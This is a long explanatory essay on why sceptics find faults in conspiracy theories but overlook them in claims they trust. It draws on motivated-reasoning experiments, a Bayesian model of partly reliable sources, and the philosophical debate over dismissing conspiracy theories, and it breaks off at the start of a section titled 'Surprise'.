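# Why Sceptics Spot the Faults in Conspiracy Theories, and What This Implies for Disagreement

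## What the asymmetry is

People who distrust a conspiracy theory from the start often find real faults in the case for it, such as misquoted documents, bad statistics, and overlooked innocent explanations. But they can miss the same kinds of faults in claims they trust. Psychologists study this asymmetry as part of motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusions one wants to reach. Philosophers encounter it when they ask whether anyone may dismiss a conspiracy theory without hearing the case for it, and what two well-informed people should do when they find that they disagree.

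Suppose that a reader, Ruth, receives two reports on the same pesticide in one week. One is by a campaign group she thinks is dishonest, and it concludes that the manufacturer and the regulator hid evidence of harm. The other is by the regulator, which she trusts, and it concludes that the pesticide is safe. Each report relies on a survey of only forty farm workers, has no comparison group, and leaves out the workers who quit before the end. Ruth reads the campaign group's report closely, looks up the survey, and finds all three faults. She reads only the summary of the regulator's report, finds roughly what she expected, and looks no further. If asked, she would say that the regulator's report is better and cite the three faults in the other one. Her criticisms are correct, but they don't show that the regulator's report is better, because she never checked it for the same faults.

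### The terms

In the neutral sense, a conspiracy theory is an explanation of an event by a secret plot, whether or not the explanation is true. Cassam (2023), in *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?*, gives the example of the standard history of the Gunpowder Plot of 1605, in which Guy Fawkes and a few others planned to blow up the English Parliament. The 9/11 Commission's account of an al-Qaeda plot is also a conspiracy theory in this sense. Cassam favours a narrower, "critical" definition, which covers only theories that are speculative, contrary to received wisdom, convoluted, mostly the work of amateurs, and built so that evidence against the plot is taken as further evidence of it. This definition includes the theory that 9/11 was an inside job but excludes the Commission's account.

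Most ordinary speakers also seem to hear a criticism in the term. For *What is a Conspiracy Theory?*, Napolitano and Reuter (2021) asked fifty people to name three conditions that anything must meet to be a conspiracy theory. Three coders sorted the answers and, depending on the coder, between 66 and 74% of participants had a notion that was not mainly descriptive; they wrote things like "no evidence" or "crazy". In a collection of 68,640 Reddit comments, 25 of the 50 most common adjectives directly before "conspiracy theory" were negative, compared with 6 of the 50 most common before "theory" alone. For many people, a conspiracy theory need not even involve a plot. In another of the paper's experiments, participants tended to accept the label for a man's belief that aliens built an Inca temple, although he believed that everyone at the time had known about it and that the evidence had simply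 been lost.

This report uses "conspiracy theory" in its neutral sense. If the term meant "badly supported theory", the theories would be faulty by definition, and nobody could ask whether sceptics find faults because the theories are worse or because the sceptics look harder. Leaving the term vague also causes problems. *Genuine Generalism*, a paper on whether one may distrust conspiracy theories as a class, argues that the philosophers' dispute over that question is, as it stands, merely verbal, because each side is right given what it means by the term.

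A conspiracy theory usually contradicts an official account, the explanation that public bodies, experts or news organisations give. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* notes that the philosopher David Coady makes this conflict part of the definition.

A sceptic is someone who doubts a given claim before examining the case for it, and a debunker is a sceptic who sets out to show publicly what is wrong with it. Both words can apply to people who believe conspiracy theories as well as to people who reject them. The economist and journalist Harford (2021), in *What conspiracy theorists don’t believe is more important than what they do*, points out that holding outlandish beliefs requires a great deal of disbelief. To think in early 2021 that Donald Trump was still president, followers of the QAnon movement first had to doubt the news media, the courts, the military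 and the experts. Believers in a conspiracy theory are, in this sense, sceptics about the official account.

The sceptic starts from a default prior, which is the probability a person gives a claim, or a type of claim, before looking at the case for it. One person might put the chance that any given assassination involved a hidden second gunman at one in a hundred, and another at one in three, before either has read about that assassination.

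Source distrust is a low estimate of the chance that a source is honest and competent. A source may have only one of these qualities, like a knowledgeable liar or an honest witness with bad eyesight. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, a survey of how people guard against misinformation from others, think that honesty is the bigger worry, because other people are wrong about as often as we are but have interests of their own. They also argue that people can trust a source and stay vigilant, just as pedestrians on a crowded street trust one another not to collide but still pay some attention to where others are going.

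A fault is a real defect in an argument or study, such as an invalid step, a false premise, bad data or an overlooked explanation. The philosopher Lee Basham's list of "internal faults" in conspiracy theories, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes inconsistency, gaps in the explanation, implausible motives and failed predictions. Other kinds of theory can have all of these faults too. Every theory also has "errant data", which are observations that it contradicts or leaves unexplained. Some witnesses to the Kennedy assassination reported hearing more than the three shots that the official account allows, and some conspiracy theories about 9/11 cannot explain the video in which Osama bin Laden claims responsibility. An errant observation may point to a fault in the theory or may simply be wrong, so a critic who counts every one as a fault will count too many.

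Selective scrutiny, finally, is what Ruth did: spending more effort looking for faults in unwelcome or distrusted claims than in welcome or trusted ones.

### Distrust, disbelief and dislike

Ruth distrusts the campaign group, disbelieves its conclusion, and dislikes it because it would mean that a regulator she respects had lied. Any of these attitudes might have made her pick up the pencil, but they are separate. Someone who distrusts a habitual liar will still believe him when he says it is raining if they can see the rain through the window. Someone can also trust a careful, honest friend but disbelieve the friend's report of seeing a dead uncle at the bus stop. And a patient who gets a bad result from a good laboratory may dislike the result without distrusting or disbelieving it.

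Experimenters have to seek out such mixed cases. For *The Heart Trumps the Head*, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017) recruited 900 Americans online during the 2016 US presidential election, balancing the sample so that about half wanted one candidate to win but expected the other to. Of the 811 people in the final analysis, 314 wanted Trump and expected Clinton, and 91 wanted Clinton and expected Trump. Each participant predicted the winner, read a passage about polls that pointed to one of the two, then predicted again. People shifted further towards the polls when these favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not the polls matched what they had expected. There was no sign that people favoured evidence that fitted their expectations. Polls that went against expectation moved people more, though that gap became trivial once Tappin and colleagues set aside the more confident half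 of the sample, many of whom had little room to become surer. So a desire can influence judgment even when it conflicts with what a person believes. But the participants were revising a forecast, and were not asked to look for faults in anything.

Outside elections where they dislike the favourite, people mostly believe what they want to be true, so either the belief or the preference could explain a hostile reading of evidence. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) call this problem "observational equivalence" in their review of the field, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*. Celniker and Ditto's *Of preferences and priors* (2024) is closer to Ruth's situation. Its four studies, with 4,010 participants, compared people who knew the results of politically relevant science when they judged it with people who did not. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, participants said separately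 whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then rated the methods of a made-up study. Belief and preference each biased the ratings.

The distinction matters because the attitudes affect where a reader looks for faults. Someone who distrusts the source will want to know whether the forty farm workers exist. Someone who merely disbelieves the conclusion expects a faulty step somewhere, even in honest work. Dislike gives a reader a reason to want a fault but no information about where one might be.

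### Rejecting a theory without finding anything wrong with it

Ruth at least read the report, but people often reject conspiracy theories without reading anything about them. *Conspiracy Theorists Aren't Ignorant. They're Bad At Epistemology*, a blog essay, admits that its writer knows less about how to show that the Earth is round than most flat-earthers probably do. A flat-earther who used to visit the writer's campus had an argument about two kinds of eclipse. People who rejected it had no special knowledge of eclipses, but they sensibly reasoned that the top science journals would not all have missed such a serious flaw in the accepted account. The essay's complaint is that people often believe they have found a fault in a claim when they have only rejected it.

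The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that people who reject a conspiracy theory without effort have not shown that they can tell true theories from false ones. Either the theory was not aimed at them, in which case they deserve about as much credit as an English speaker who resists a sales pitch in Chinese, or they are so biased against it that they would have rejected a true theory too. Being right this time gives them false confidence, which leaves them exposed to theories that suit their own prejudices.

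Alexander sets this against three deliberately caricatured attitudes to conspiracy theories. The "Idiocy" view is that only stupid people fall for them, but an intelligent person who believes this and meets a convincing one will conclude that it cannot be a conspiracy theory. On the "Intellect" view, conspiracy theories are ordinary hypotheses with much worse odds, and deserve the same kind of discussion as any other. On the "Infohazard" view, they are traps that can catch clever people too, so it is best to stay away and trust the experts. Alexander, who has argued at length about the supposed COVID-19 remedy ivermectin, has some sympathy for Intellect. He thinks it is reasonably compatible with Infohazard, because false arguments can closely resemble true ones and being clever is not much protection.

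Some of this comes from a personal grievance, which Alexander recalls in a passage quoted in the blog essay. As a teenager, Alexander believed a version of the Atlantis story, partly because of what looked like pyramids under the sea, and looked up what sceptics said about it. They said that believers were stupid or racist and that no mainstream historian agreed, but none of them explained the pyramids. Alexander went diving and saw the formations, and only later learned enough geology to understand how natural processes make rocks that look artificial. The sceptics were right about Atlantis, but by Alexander's account they hadn't identified the fault in the argument that made the story persuasive.

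These two options don't cover every case, though. A geologist who had seen such rocks before could dismiss the underwater pyramids in a minute while being in the intended audience and having no significant bias. Deference to experts is also hard to classify. It leads people to reject true theories whenever the experts are wrong, which puts it on the wrong side of Alexander's line, yet Alexander himself advises newcomers to trust experts over their own judgment as a first approximation. Deference can still be the best policy available to someone with no time to learn geology. The argument does support a narrower conclusion, that an effortless correct rejection is, by itself, little evidence of how skilled the person is.

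### The argument in five premises

Ruth's case generalises into an argument about what sceptics may infer from the faults they find:

1. Distrust increases the search for faults.
2. More search finds more real faults.
3. Trusted claims get less search.
4. So a tally of the faults found does not compare the quality of the two cases.
5. The other camp is in the mirror-image position.

The argument requires distrust to make people read a claim, but it might make them ignore it. Vervet and rhesus monkeys stop acting on alarm calls from an individual that has given a series of false alarms, and Sperber and colleagues suggest that they may treat the calls as noise. Many people treat a newspaper they despise the same way. The opening premise therefore applies only to people who engage with claims they distrust, as debunkers do by definition, and it assumes that they put more effort into the claims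 they distrust more. It also assumes that distrust changes how much they scrutinise a claim, not which standards they apply. Hutmacher and colleagues separate these two accounts of how motivated reasoners evaluate information. On a "quantity" account, people think harder about what they would rather reject and accept the rest with little scrutiny. On a "quality" account, they switch standards, choosing whichever comparison or rule of inference gives the answer they prefer. If Ruth had noticed the missing comparison group in both reports but excused it in one, more reading would not have made her judgement fair.

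Searching harder finds more real faults only if there are faults left to find and the detection rate, the probability of finding a fault that is there, rises with effort. A motivated critic can also produce ingenious objections that identify no real fault. Harford says people easily write long lists of reasons to doubt positions they dislike, but such a list may contain few defects that a neutral referee would accept.

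The asymmetry is that a person searches for faults less in claims they trust than in other claims that matter to them about equally. Checking takes effort, and Sperber and colleagues expect people to put almost none into statements that make no difference to them, such as the result in a sport they do not follow. If someone with no interest in football never checks the scores, that is not evidence that they trust the broadcaster. Ruth's two reports are a suitable comparison because a false conclusion in either would matter to her.

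The statement about the tally follows from the ones before it if readers don't correct for their own detection rates. The number of faults a reader can expect to find is the number present multiplied by the detection rate. Say that two longer reports contain ten faults each, and that the reader's detection rate is 0.6 for the distrusted one and 0.1 for the trusted one. The expected tally is six against one. A reader who found every fault would get the same tally from two reports that contained six faults and one, so nobody can distinguish the two situations from the count alone. A reader who knew both detection rates could divide six by 0.6 and one by 0.1 to recover the ten faults in each report, so the inference depends on readers not knowing their rates or not bothering to adjust. It also matters whether someone else has already searched, as when hostile referees have gone through the regulator's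 report before Ruth reads it lightly. Faults also differ in weight, since one fabricated table can discredit a report that would have survived a dozen arithmetical slips. The six faults are still real. They count against the report that contains them, and may be enough to discredit it without any comparison.

For the asymmetry to be mirrored, the other camp must distrust what this camp trusts and search for faults accordingly. Harford's point about disbelief makes this plausible, since the campaign group's supporters presumably look for faults in the regulator's report. The two camps may not be equally biased. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from party politics. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) pooled experiments on partisan bias and found average effects of nearly the same size in American liberals (r = 0.235) and conservatives (r = 0.255). But liberals and conservatives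 are not sceptics and believers about a secret plot, and the experiments measured bias in judging information, not time spent looking for faults. Still, the biases need not be equal. As long as they run in opposite directions, each camp can end up with a longer list of faults in the other's case than in its own, even if one case is far better than the other.

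## When distrust is justified before a claim is examined

Ruth distrusted the campaign group before she opened its report, and that may have been reasonable. A group that has published invented figures may do so again. The more of the report she has to take on the group's word, the more her distrust should affect how she reads it.

### Testimony and checkable arguments

In testimony, the evidence for a claim is that someone has made it. A patient who accepts a treatment on a doctor's advice usually knows nothing about the trials. The advice is evidence that the treatment works because the doctor is more likely to give it if the treatment works than if it doesn't. How much more likely depends on the doctor's honesty and competence. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes testimony from cases where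 a source only passes on evidence from elsewhere. A doctor who receives a blood result needs the laboratory to have tested the right sample, but doesn't need its opinion on the diagnosis.

People seem to consider the source when they judge evidence. For *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues to judge. In one, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because one experiment, or fifty, found no side effects. Dave had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be. Both the number of experiments and the source affected the ratings, and the number made more difference when the source was *Science*. This is sensible, because fifty experiments are much better evidence than one only if they took place, and the email gives little assurance that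 they did.

A valid proof from premises the reader already knows is just as good if a liar wrote it. For arguments like that, the traditional textbook rule against attacking the speaker is correct. But most real arguments lie between a bare assertion and a proof, as Collins and colleagues point out. Ruth can see that the campaign group's survey had no comparison group, but not whether the forty farm workers exist, or whether the group ran three surveys and published the most alarming one. A dishonest source can mislead people using only true statements, and a reader who checks every line won't notice what is missing. So distrust gives Ruth a good reason to discount whatever she can't verify and to wonder about omissions, but no reason to think that a step she has checked is invalid.

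### A model of a partly reliable source

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of testimony from a source that may be unreliable. The listener assigns a default prior *h* to the claim and a probability *r* to the source being reliable. A reliable source reports the truth, while an unreliable one asserts the claim with probability *a*, whether the claim is true or false.

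Suppose that the source asserts the claim. If the claim is true, this report had probability r + (1−r)a, because a reliable source was certain to make it and an unreliable one would make it with probability *a*. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source would make it, so the report had probability (1−r)a. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the listener's new probability for the claim:

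h(r + (1−r)a) / [h(r + (1−r)a) + (1−h)(1−r)a]

The report is also evidence about the source. A reliable source asserts the claim only if it is true, which has probability *h*, while an unreliable one asserts it with probability *a*. So the new probability that the source is reliable is:

rh / [rh + (1−r)a]

Suppose r = 0.6 and a = 0.5. The source then asserts a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2. If a listener already thought the claim fairly likely, with h = 0.6, the report raises the claim's probability to 0.48/0.56, or 0.86, and trust in the source to 0.36/0.56, or 0.64. If a listener thought the claim very unlikely, with h = 0.05, the report raises its probability to 0.04/0.23, or 0.17, but lowers trust in the source to 0.03/0.23, or 0.13. Both listeners heard the same report and began with the same trust in the source, but the first now trusts it slightly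 more and the second has lost most of that trust.

A listener's trust in a source rises if *h*, the probability they give the claim, is greater than *a*, the probability that an unreliable source would assert it, and falls if *h* is smaller. If an unreliable partisan campaign group would allege a cover-up whatever the facts, *a* is 1, and the allegation cannot increase anyone's trust in the group. Even for the listener with *h* = 0.6, trust in the group would fall from 0.6 to 0.47, while belief in the claim would rise to 0.79.

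The loss of trust carries over to other subjects. Suppose the source next makes an unrelated claim, which both listeners consider as likely as not. The listener whose trust is now 0.64 will raise the claim's probability to 0.82, while the one whose trust is 0.13 will raise it only to 0.57. Nobody has shown that the source's first claim was false. The sceptical listener distrusts the source because they found that claim improbable, so if their default prior was badly founded, their distrust is too.

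The figure of 0.17 already accounts for the chance that the source is unreliable. A listener whose trust has fallen to 0.13 might mistakenly reassess the same report with r = 0.13 and arrive at 0.06 for the claim. This counts the claim's improbability twice, first to lower trust in the source and then, through that lower trust, to lower belief in the claim.

There is also a limit to how much a partly reliable source can change a listener's belief, as Hahn and colleagues show. With *r* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, a report multiplies the odds on a claim by at most four, however conclusive the source says its evidence is. A listener who starts at even odds can't get past a probability of 0.8. A single source would need an *r* of 0.9 to bring the listener who starts at 0.05 up to even odds.

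### Whether people update their trust this way

In the first of five experiments by Collins and colleagues, 99 people, most recruited through mailing lists at Lund University in Sweden, rated from 0 to 10 how convincing a claim was, learned who was making it, and rated it again. Some read that the best remedy for a severe cough is plenty to drink, and others that it is valium. The speaker was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. An earlier conference paper by Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015) lists the other pairs of speakers, which included a retired meteorologist and a five-year-old with a toy weather station. Reliable sources raised the ratings by 1.84 points on average, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.72.

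Another 131 people rated the speakers instead, before and after reading what they said. Expected claims raised a speaker's rating by 0.45 points and unexpected ones lowered it by 1.12, as the model predicts. When Collins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, expected claims again raised the ratings, by 0.51. But ratings fell by an average of only 0.20 after unexpected claims, and the data were compatible with no fall.

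The claims may partly explain the weaker result. The Lund participants rated the unexpected claims 2.96 out of 10 on average before they heard about a source, but the Mechanical Turk participants rated them 4.31. If these ratings work roughly like probabilities, the Mechanical Turk participants found the claims only slightly improbable, and the model predicts only a small loss of trust.

In the last experiment, 416 participants imagined overhearing someone make an expected or an unexpected claim, and then hearing the same person make an unfamiliar one, for example that a new medicine called Fluentem prevents heart attacks. They rated the unfamiliar claim 0.64 points higher if the earlier claim had been an expected one. They were not asked about the speaker's reliability, so they revised their trust without a prompt and applied it to a different claim. Comparisons with a group that heard only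 the unfamiliar claim were inconclusive, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from trust gained and how much from trust lost. Together, the experiments support the direction of the model's updates, but they didn't test whether people revise their trust by the right amount.

In the model, an unreliable source is uninformative, so its word can never make a claim less probable, yet the drug addict and the five-year-old lowered people's ratings. Collins and colleagues prefer a rival model, by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, in which a source can be "anti-reliable", meaning that it tends to assert the opposite of the truth. A simpler explanation may be that participants, who first saw each claim without a source, assumed that it came from someone competent. Learning that it came from a five-year-old would then lower their ratings, even if they didn't think that five-year-olds are usually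 wrong about the weather.

Harris (2024), in *Where conspiracy theories come from, what they do, and what to do*, warns against treating an unreliable source as a reliably wrong one. Russian news media spread a false story that the Ukrainian military had shot down flight MH17 in 2014, but they also report true allegations, possibly to make the false ones more credible. So when they report a plot, that is little evidence that it exists and no evidence that it doesn't. Harris notes that anyone who automatically believes the opposite of what a source says is letting that source determine their beliefs.

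### The case for a low default prior

A listener can have a prior about a kind of claim as well as about a source. Generalism holds that conspiracy theories as a class deserve suspicion before anyone looks at the evidence for a particular one. Particularism holds that people should judge each theory on its own evidence. If "conspiracy theory" covers every explanation by a secret plot, generalism looks hopeless, because it would cast doubt on the account that senators plotted to murder Julius Caesar. The serious dispute is about theories that contradict an official account.

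Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, defends a moderate generalism that starts from the observation that most events leave far more traces than anyone needs to establish that they happened. A murderer who wipes away the fingerprints still has to remove each footprint separately. A plot that involves many people over several weeks leaves even more traces. On the evening of 11 September 2001, the director of the CIA could already tell the president that al-Qaeda was behind the attacks, and evidence from many independent sources has since confirmed it. Bringing down the Twin Towers with explosives would have taken dozens or hundreds of people weeks of preparation, yet no employee or visitor noticed anything, and nobody has confessed.

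Early in an investigation, a lack of evidence for a plot means little, since nobody has looked properly. As the years pass, believers have to accept that there was probably nothing to find or suppose that the investigators were part of the plot. In Boudry's example, the Kennedy assassination, a plot in which Lee Harvey Oswald acted on orders from the Mafia needs only a few people. Explaining why the Warren Commission, the official inquiry, found that he acted alone may require a cover-up by the Commission, and explaining why nobody has exposed the cover-up requires a still larger plot. Each larger plot should have left more evidence, and that is missing too. Boudry's rule of thumb is to give up a theory once it requires conspirators with superhuman cleverness and power.

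This leads to the objection that conspiracy theories are self-sealing, meaning that believers can turn any evidence against the plot into evidence for it. The *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* purports to record a Jewish plot for world domination. After *The Times* exposed it as a forgery in 1921, many of its admirers dismissed the exposure as part of the plot. Boudry argues that such replies are hard to answer because real conspirators do hide evidence and plant false trails, so anyone who takes a plot seriously should expect some of both.

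A believer can say that a cover-up explains why the evidence is missing, but an empty-handed search still can't make the plot more probable. If there was no plot, a search for the plotters' papers will find no genuine ones. If there was a plot, the search might find some. Finding nothing therefore lowers the odds of a plot, unless the plotters were certain to destroy everything, in which case the odds stay the same. Plotters that capable must be rarer than ordinary ones, so a theory that needs them should start with a lower prior probability.

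Boudry's argument is weak where it relies on evidence that plots usually come out, because we only know about the ones that did. Boudry concedes that if some groups can hide large plots perfectly, the argument from traces begs the question against them, but answers that theories immune to evidence are too easy to produce. For any event, someone can find gaps in the official account, pick a party that benefited, and explain away the lack of proof. People have done this even with Watergate, claiming that President Nixon's enemies staged it. In a 2013 Gallup poll, 61% of Americans thought that Oswald hadn't acted alone, but no single culprit was named by more than 13%. If the evidence fits the Mafia, the CIA and Fidel Castro equally well, each of those theories can have only a share of the probability that there was a plot. That is a good reason for a low prior on any particular theory, but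 not for doubting that there was some plot.

Boudry also argues that because major events attract conspiracy theories whether or not anyone conspired, the existence of a theory is hardly any evidence of a plot. This is right, but the theory's existence isn't evidence against a plot either. Suppose that allegations follow 95% of events with a hidden plot behind them and 90% of events without one. After hearing the allegation, someone who put the chance of a plot at one in a hundred will still be at about one in a hundred, and someone who put it at one in three will be at about 35%. The low prior has to come from how rare hidden plots are, which is what the two of them disagree about.

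Harris instead bases generalism on conflict with authority. He defines conspiracy theories as allegations of conspiracy that conflict with the claims of the relevant authorities, where authority depends on credentials and positions. Conflict with a consensus of such authorities is a strong reason to doubt any claim, including these, even though some of the theories turn out to be true. If 50,000 people in a stadium know that one seat has a golden ticket under it, each of them should doubt that it is under their own seat, including the person who is about to find it. The fans can be this doubtful because they know the odds, whereas people judging conspiracy theories have to estimate how often the authorities are wrong, which will differ between subjects. Harris discusses a massacre of emigrants in the American West by white Mormons disguised as Native Americans. White Americans of the time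 gave little credence to Native American witnesses, so the authorities' account was weaker evidence than usual.

### The case for judging each theory separately

Dentith (2021), in *Debunking conspiracy theories*, argues for particularism from the fact that conspiracies happen. If people had taken Nixon's word about Watergate, the plot might never have come to light, and much the same is true of the intelligence failures behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In Dentith's view, people can dismiss a theory only if somebody has checked it. This matters for low priors, because if everyone treated the rarity of known plots as a reason not to look for more, plots would seem rare whether they were or not.

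Dentith also thinks that a reasonable default depends on where a person lives. Romanians have grounds for suspicion because they have lived through the Ceaușescu regime and then a series of corrupt governments. A resident of a more open society may lack such grounds. Boudry partly agrees, because a lack of evidence means less in a country where the state can silence witnesses. Dentith adds that the openness of Western democracies is fairly recent and might not last.

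Dentith thinks the word "debunking" is part of the problem, because anyone who sets out to debunk a theory has decided on the verdict before looking. Scientists don't normally say they are debunking a new hypothesis when they test it, even though most hypotheses fail. Dentith prefers the word "investigating". The complaint is fair about debunkers, but someone who calls the same work an investigation can be just as sure of the answer beforehand. The name matters less than whether the person would notice, and publish, evidence that the theory was right.

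Dentith proposes investigating conspiracy theories through "communities of inquiry" that include experts, members of the public, believers and sceptics, and that publish minority reports when their members disagree. The model is the commission that the philosopher John Dewey formed in the 1930s to look into the Moscow trials. Soviet courts had convicted Stalin's opponents of conspiring to bring Leon Trotsky back to power, so the official account was itself a conspiracy theory. Dewey and ten colleagues found that the trials were a sham and the conspiracy didn't exist.

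Harris replies that such groups could examine only a few theories, and that people who distrust ordinary experts may not trust these groups either. He also answers the argument that dismissing theories helps conspirators. He points out that conspirators invent some conspiracy theories to smear an opponent or distract from a real problem, and may want people to investigate them.

Generalists and particularists are partly answering different questions. A default prior concerns what to believe before looking, while Dentith is mainly concerned with whether someone should look. If there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that a government lied to justify going to war, it is reasonable to disbelieve the claim, but the chance is still far too high to ignore. Harris accepts that somebody should consider conspiracy theories, though he would leave most of the work to existing experts. The remaining disagreement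 is over how common hidden plots are and how often the authorities miss them.

### Dismissal out of hand

Even if somebody should investigate a conspiracy theory, not everyone has to. *When to Dismiss Conspiracy Theories Out of Hand* defends laypeople who reject a theory without examining it and couldn't answer its supporters if they tried. Their justification is testimony. Hardly anyone can work out for themselves how many bullets hit Kennedy, so they rely on investigators and news organisations, as they do for most of what they know about the world. This justification can fail if strong evidence turns up on the other side, so it matters whether an argument that a layperson can't answer is strong evidence.

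Being unable to answer an objection is sometimes a reason to doubt one's belief. A detective who believes that Jones is guilty, and has no reply when a partner points out Jones's alibi and lack of motive, ought to be less sure. But failing to find an answer is informative only if one would probably have found it had there been one. An expert who has worked on an objection for months learns something from failing, but a layperson would be stuck whether the objection was good or bad, so they learn almost nothing from being stuck. Similarly, people can know that things move without being able to solve Zeno's paradoxes, the ancient arguments that motion is impossible.

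The paper applies this to the evidence that believers offer. A layperson can't tell whether a video on social media is a fake, but they may presume it is if it contradicts a source they know to be reliable. Nor can they evaluate calculations about how fast a building should fall. They may agree that errant data, which count against the official account, look suspicious, but still not know how serious the problem is. Ruth's three faults are similar, since a layperson can notice that a sample is small or that a study lacks a control but may not know how much it matters. Arguments from who benefited are weak for another reason, which is that people often benefit from events they didn't cause, as children do when they inherit from rich parents.

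A layperson would still have to reconsider the official account if forensic pathologists came to agree that a lone gunman couldn't have killed Kennedy, or if someone authenticated a recording of George W. Bush planning the 9/11 attacks. The defence covers only people who lack the knowledge to assess the evidence but have a reliable source, so it is narrower than a licence to dismiss counterevidence dogmatically. It permits them to reject a conspiracy theory but doesn't show that the theory is bad.

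### Watergate and the moon landing

In June 1972 police caught five men with listening equipment in the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. It was obvious at once that there had been some conspiracy, but the theory that it reached into Nixon's re-election campaign and the White House contradicted the official account, and the White House denied it.

A particularist would have wanted to know more, and would have been right. But a generalist who started with a low prior could also have avoided error by continuing to update. Suppose the prior is 0.05 and independent sources, each with r = 0.6 and a = 0.5, report evidence of a wider plot. One report raises the probability to 0.17, two to 0.46, three to 0.77 and four to 0.93. These figures assume that the sources are independent, so newspapers that copy one another count as a single source. Boudry expects a real conspiracy to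 produce this pattern, in which separate lines of evidence converge on the same people.

Dismissing conspiracy theories out of hand also works fairly well in this case. Federal investigators and reporters soon took the wider plot seriously, and *When to Dismiss Conspiracy Theories Out of Hand* counts this as evidence for newspaper readers, who had no trusted consensus to weigh against it. Someone who treated the White House as the relevant authority would have gone wrong. A denial from the accused is very weak evidence, since they would make it whether or not they were guilty. Dentith worries that officials can use the label "conspiracy theory" to stop people from looking. Boudry notes that Dentith gave no quotation when making this point about Nixon elsewhere, but grants that using the label would have been smart for a conspirator.

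The theory that NASA faked the moon landing in a film studio is implausible on every approach. The United States had an obvious motive, since it wanted to beat the Soviet Union. But for the theory to be true, a large number of people must have kept quiet for more than half a century, and the Soviet Union, which had every reason to expose a fake, must have missed it or played along. A particularist who looks into the evidence will reject the theory as firmly as a generalist who rejects it without looking.

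People who reject the theory that the moon landings were faked can differ in what they can say about a particular argument for it. Believers often point out that no stars appear in the astronauts' photographs. A layperson who has never thought about this may still reject the theory on the strength of testimony, but only someone who knows that a camera set for brightly lit ground won't record faint stars has found the fault in the argument. Both are justified, but the layperson's justification depends entirely on the honesty and competence of other people.

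### When the authorities are what is in dispute

A believer can reply that this honesty is what they dispute. Boudry partly accepts the reply, because citing the authorities against a theory that accuses them of a cover-up begs the question. In the source model, someone who gives the official account a probability of 0.05 and hears an agency repeat it will, by the formula above, cut their trust in the agency from 0.6 to 0.13. Conspiracy believers can therefore distrust powerful sources more after each official denial without making any error in updating.

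Pointing to experts doesn't settle the matter. Tsapos (2024), in *Should we worry about conspiracy theorists rejecting experts?*, distinguishes two ideas of what an expert is. If experts are people with the right reputation, rejecting them may be only a disagreement about which institutions to trust. If they are people who really do know more, somebody first has to work out who they are. Tsapos adds that expertise on a detail doesn't always extend to the whole theory. A virologist may be able to tell whether a virus came from a laboratory, but not whether officials colluded to hide it.

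Harris answers that credentials are a useful guide in fields with a record of success, which is why people trust aeronautical engineers and not astrologers. He also thinks that theories spanning several fields are easier to refute, because an expert who can rule out one essential part has ruled out the whole. For example, an expert who shows that the lead pipe can't have been the murder weapon has refuted the theory that Mrs Scarlett killed someone with it, however little the expert knows about her. But most people also learn about these records of success from the institutions in dispute. *When to Dismiss Conspiracy Theories Out of Hand* appeals instead to a lifetime's experience of finding mainstream sources reliable, which many believers share, though with no expectation that this will change their minds. Boudry allows that someone surrounded by misinformation for years may be rational,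 given the evidence they have, in believing the next false story too.

Some claims avoid this problem because anyone can check them. In 2015 some Americans believed that a military exercise called Jade Helm 15 was a cover for a plan to occupy Texas and impose martial law. A layperson couldn't easily have disproved this at the time, but by the end of Barack Obama's presidency anyone could see that it hadn't happened. Harris argues that many theories make predictions like this, so people can learn how often these predictions fail without trusting an official investigator. The theory that NASA faked a landing in 1969 doesn't predict an event by a certain date. If a believer trusts no authority that could be cited against it, someone who wants to persuade them that it is false has to go through the arguments and find steps that both of them can check.

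## Does distrust make people look harder and find more faults?

Finding a step that both sides can check takes work. The argument about Ruth's tally assumes that distrust makes people do this work, and that doing it reveals real faults. Psychologists have tested both assumptions, though usually in separate experiments, and on students and paid online volunteers rather than debunkers.

### Distrust and close reading

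Researchers can't directly observe how hard people are thinking about a text, so they often infer it from how much the quality of the arguments affects readers' opinions. They write two messages for the same conclusion, one with strong arguments and one with weak ones, and give each to half of the participants. Careful readers should favour the conclusion more after the strong message, while people who skim should respond similarly to either.

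*Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* (Petty, Fleming and colleagues, 2001) used a message in favour of letting some students work for their university in return for free tuition. In the strong version, the university would spend the savings on research and on recruiting Nobel prize winners. In the weak version, it would buy paint, mowing equipment and flowers. The difference in opinion of the programme between people who read the strong version and people who read the weak one measures how closely they read. It doesn't measure fault-finding, because careful readers of the strong version end up more convinced than careless ones.

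Priester and Petty (1995) applied this approach to distrust in *Source Attributions and Persuasion*. They expected people who dislike mental effort to think less about a message when the speaker seemed honest, since the message would probably be accurate. In three experiments, they made a speaker seem more or less honest, either by describing the speaker's past honesty or by having the speaker argue for or against personal gain. As expected, in all three, the opinions of people with a low "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys thinking, depended less on close reading when the speaker seemed honest.

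This is good evidence that distrust of a source, and not only disbelief or dislike, affects how carefully people read. Comparing honest with dishonest speakers can't show whether distrust makes people read more carefully or trust makes them read less carefully, but Ruth's tally depends only on the difference in care.

A bigger difficulty is that people in the third experiment who enjoyed thinking read the message closely regardless of its source. Debunkers presumably enjoy argument more than most people do, so distrust may not make the people described in the first premise read any more closely. But the participants had only one short message to read. Someone who would read every line of a one-page message from any source may still not spend three evenings tracing the footnotes of a report from a source they trust.

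### Surprise

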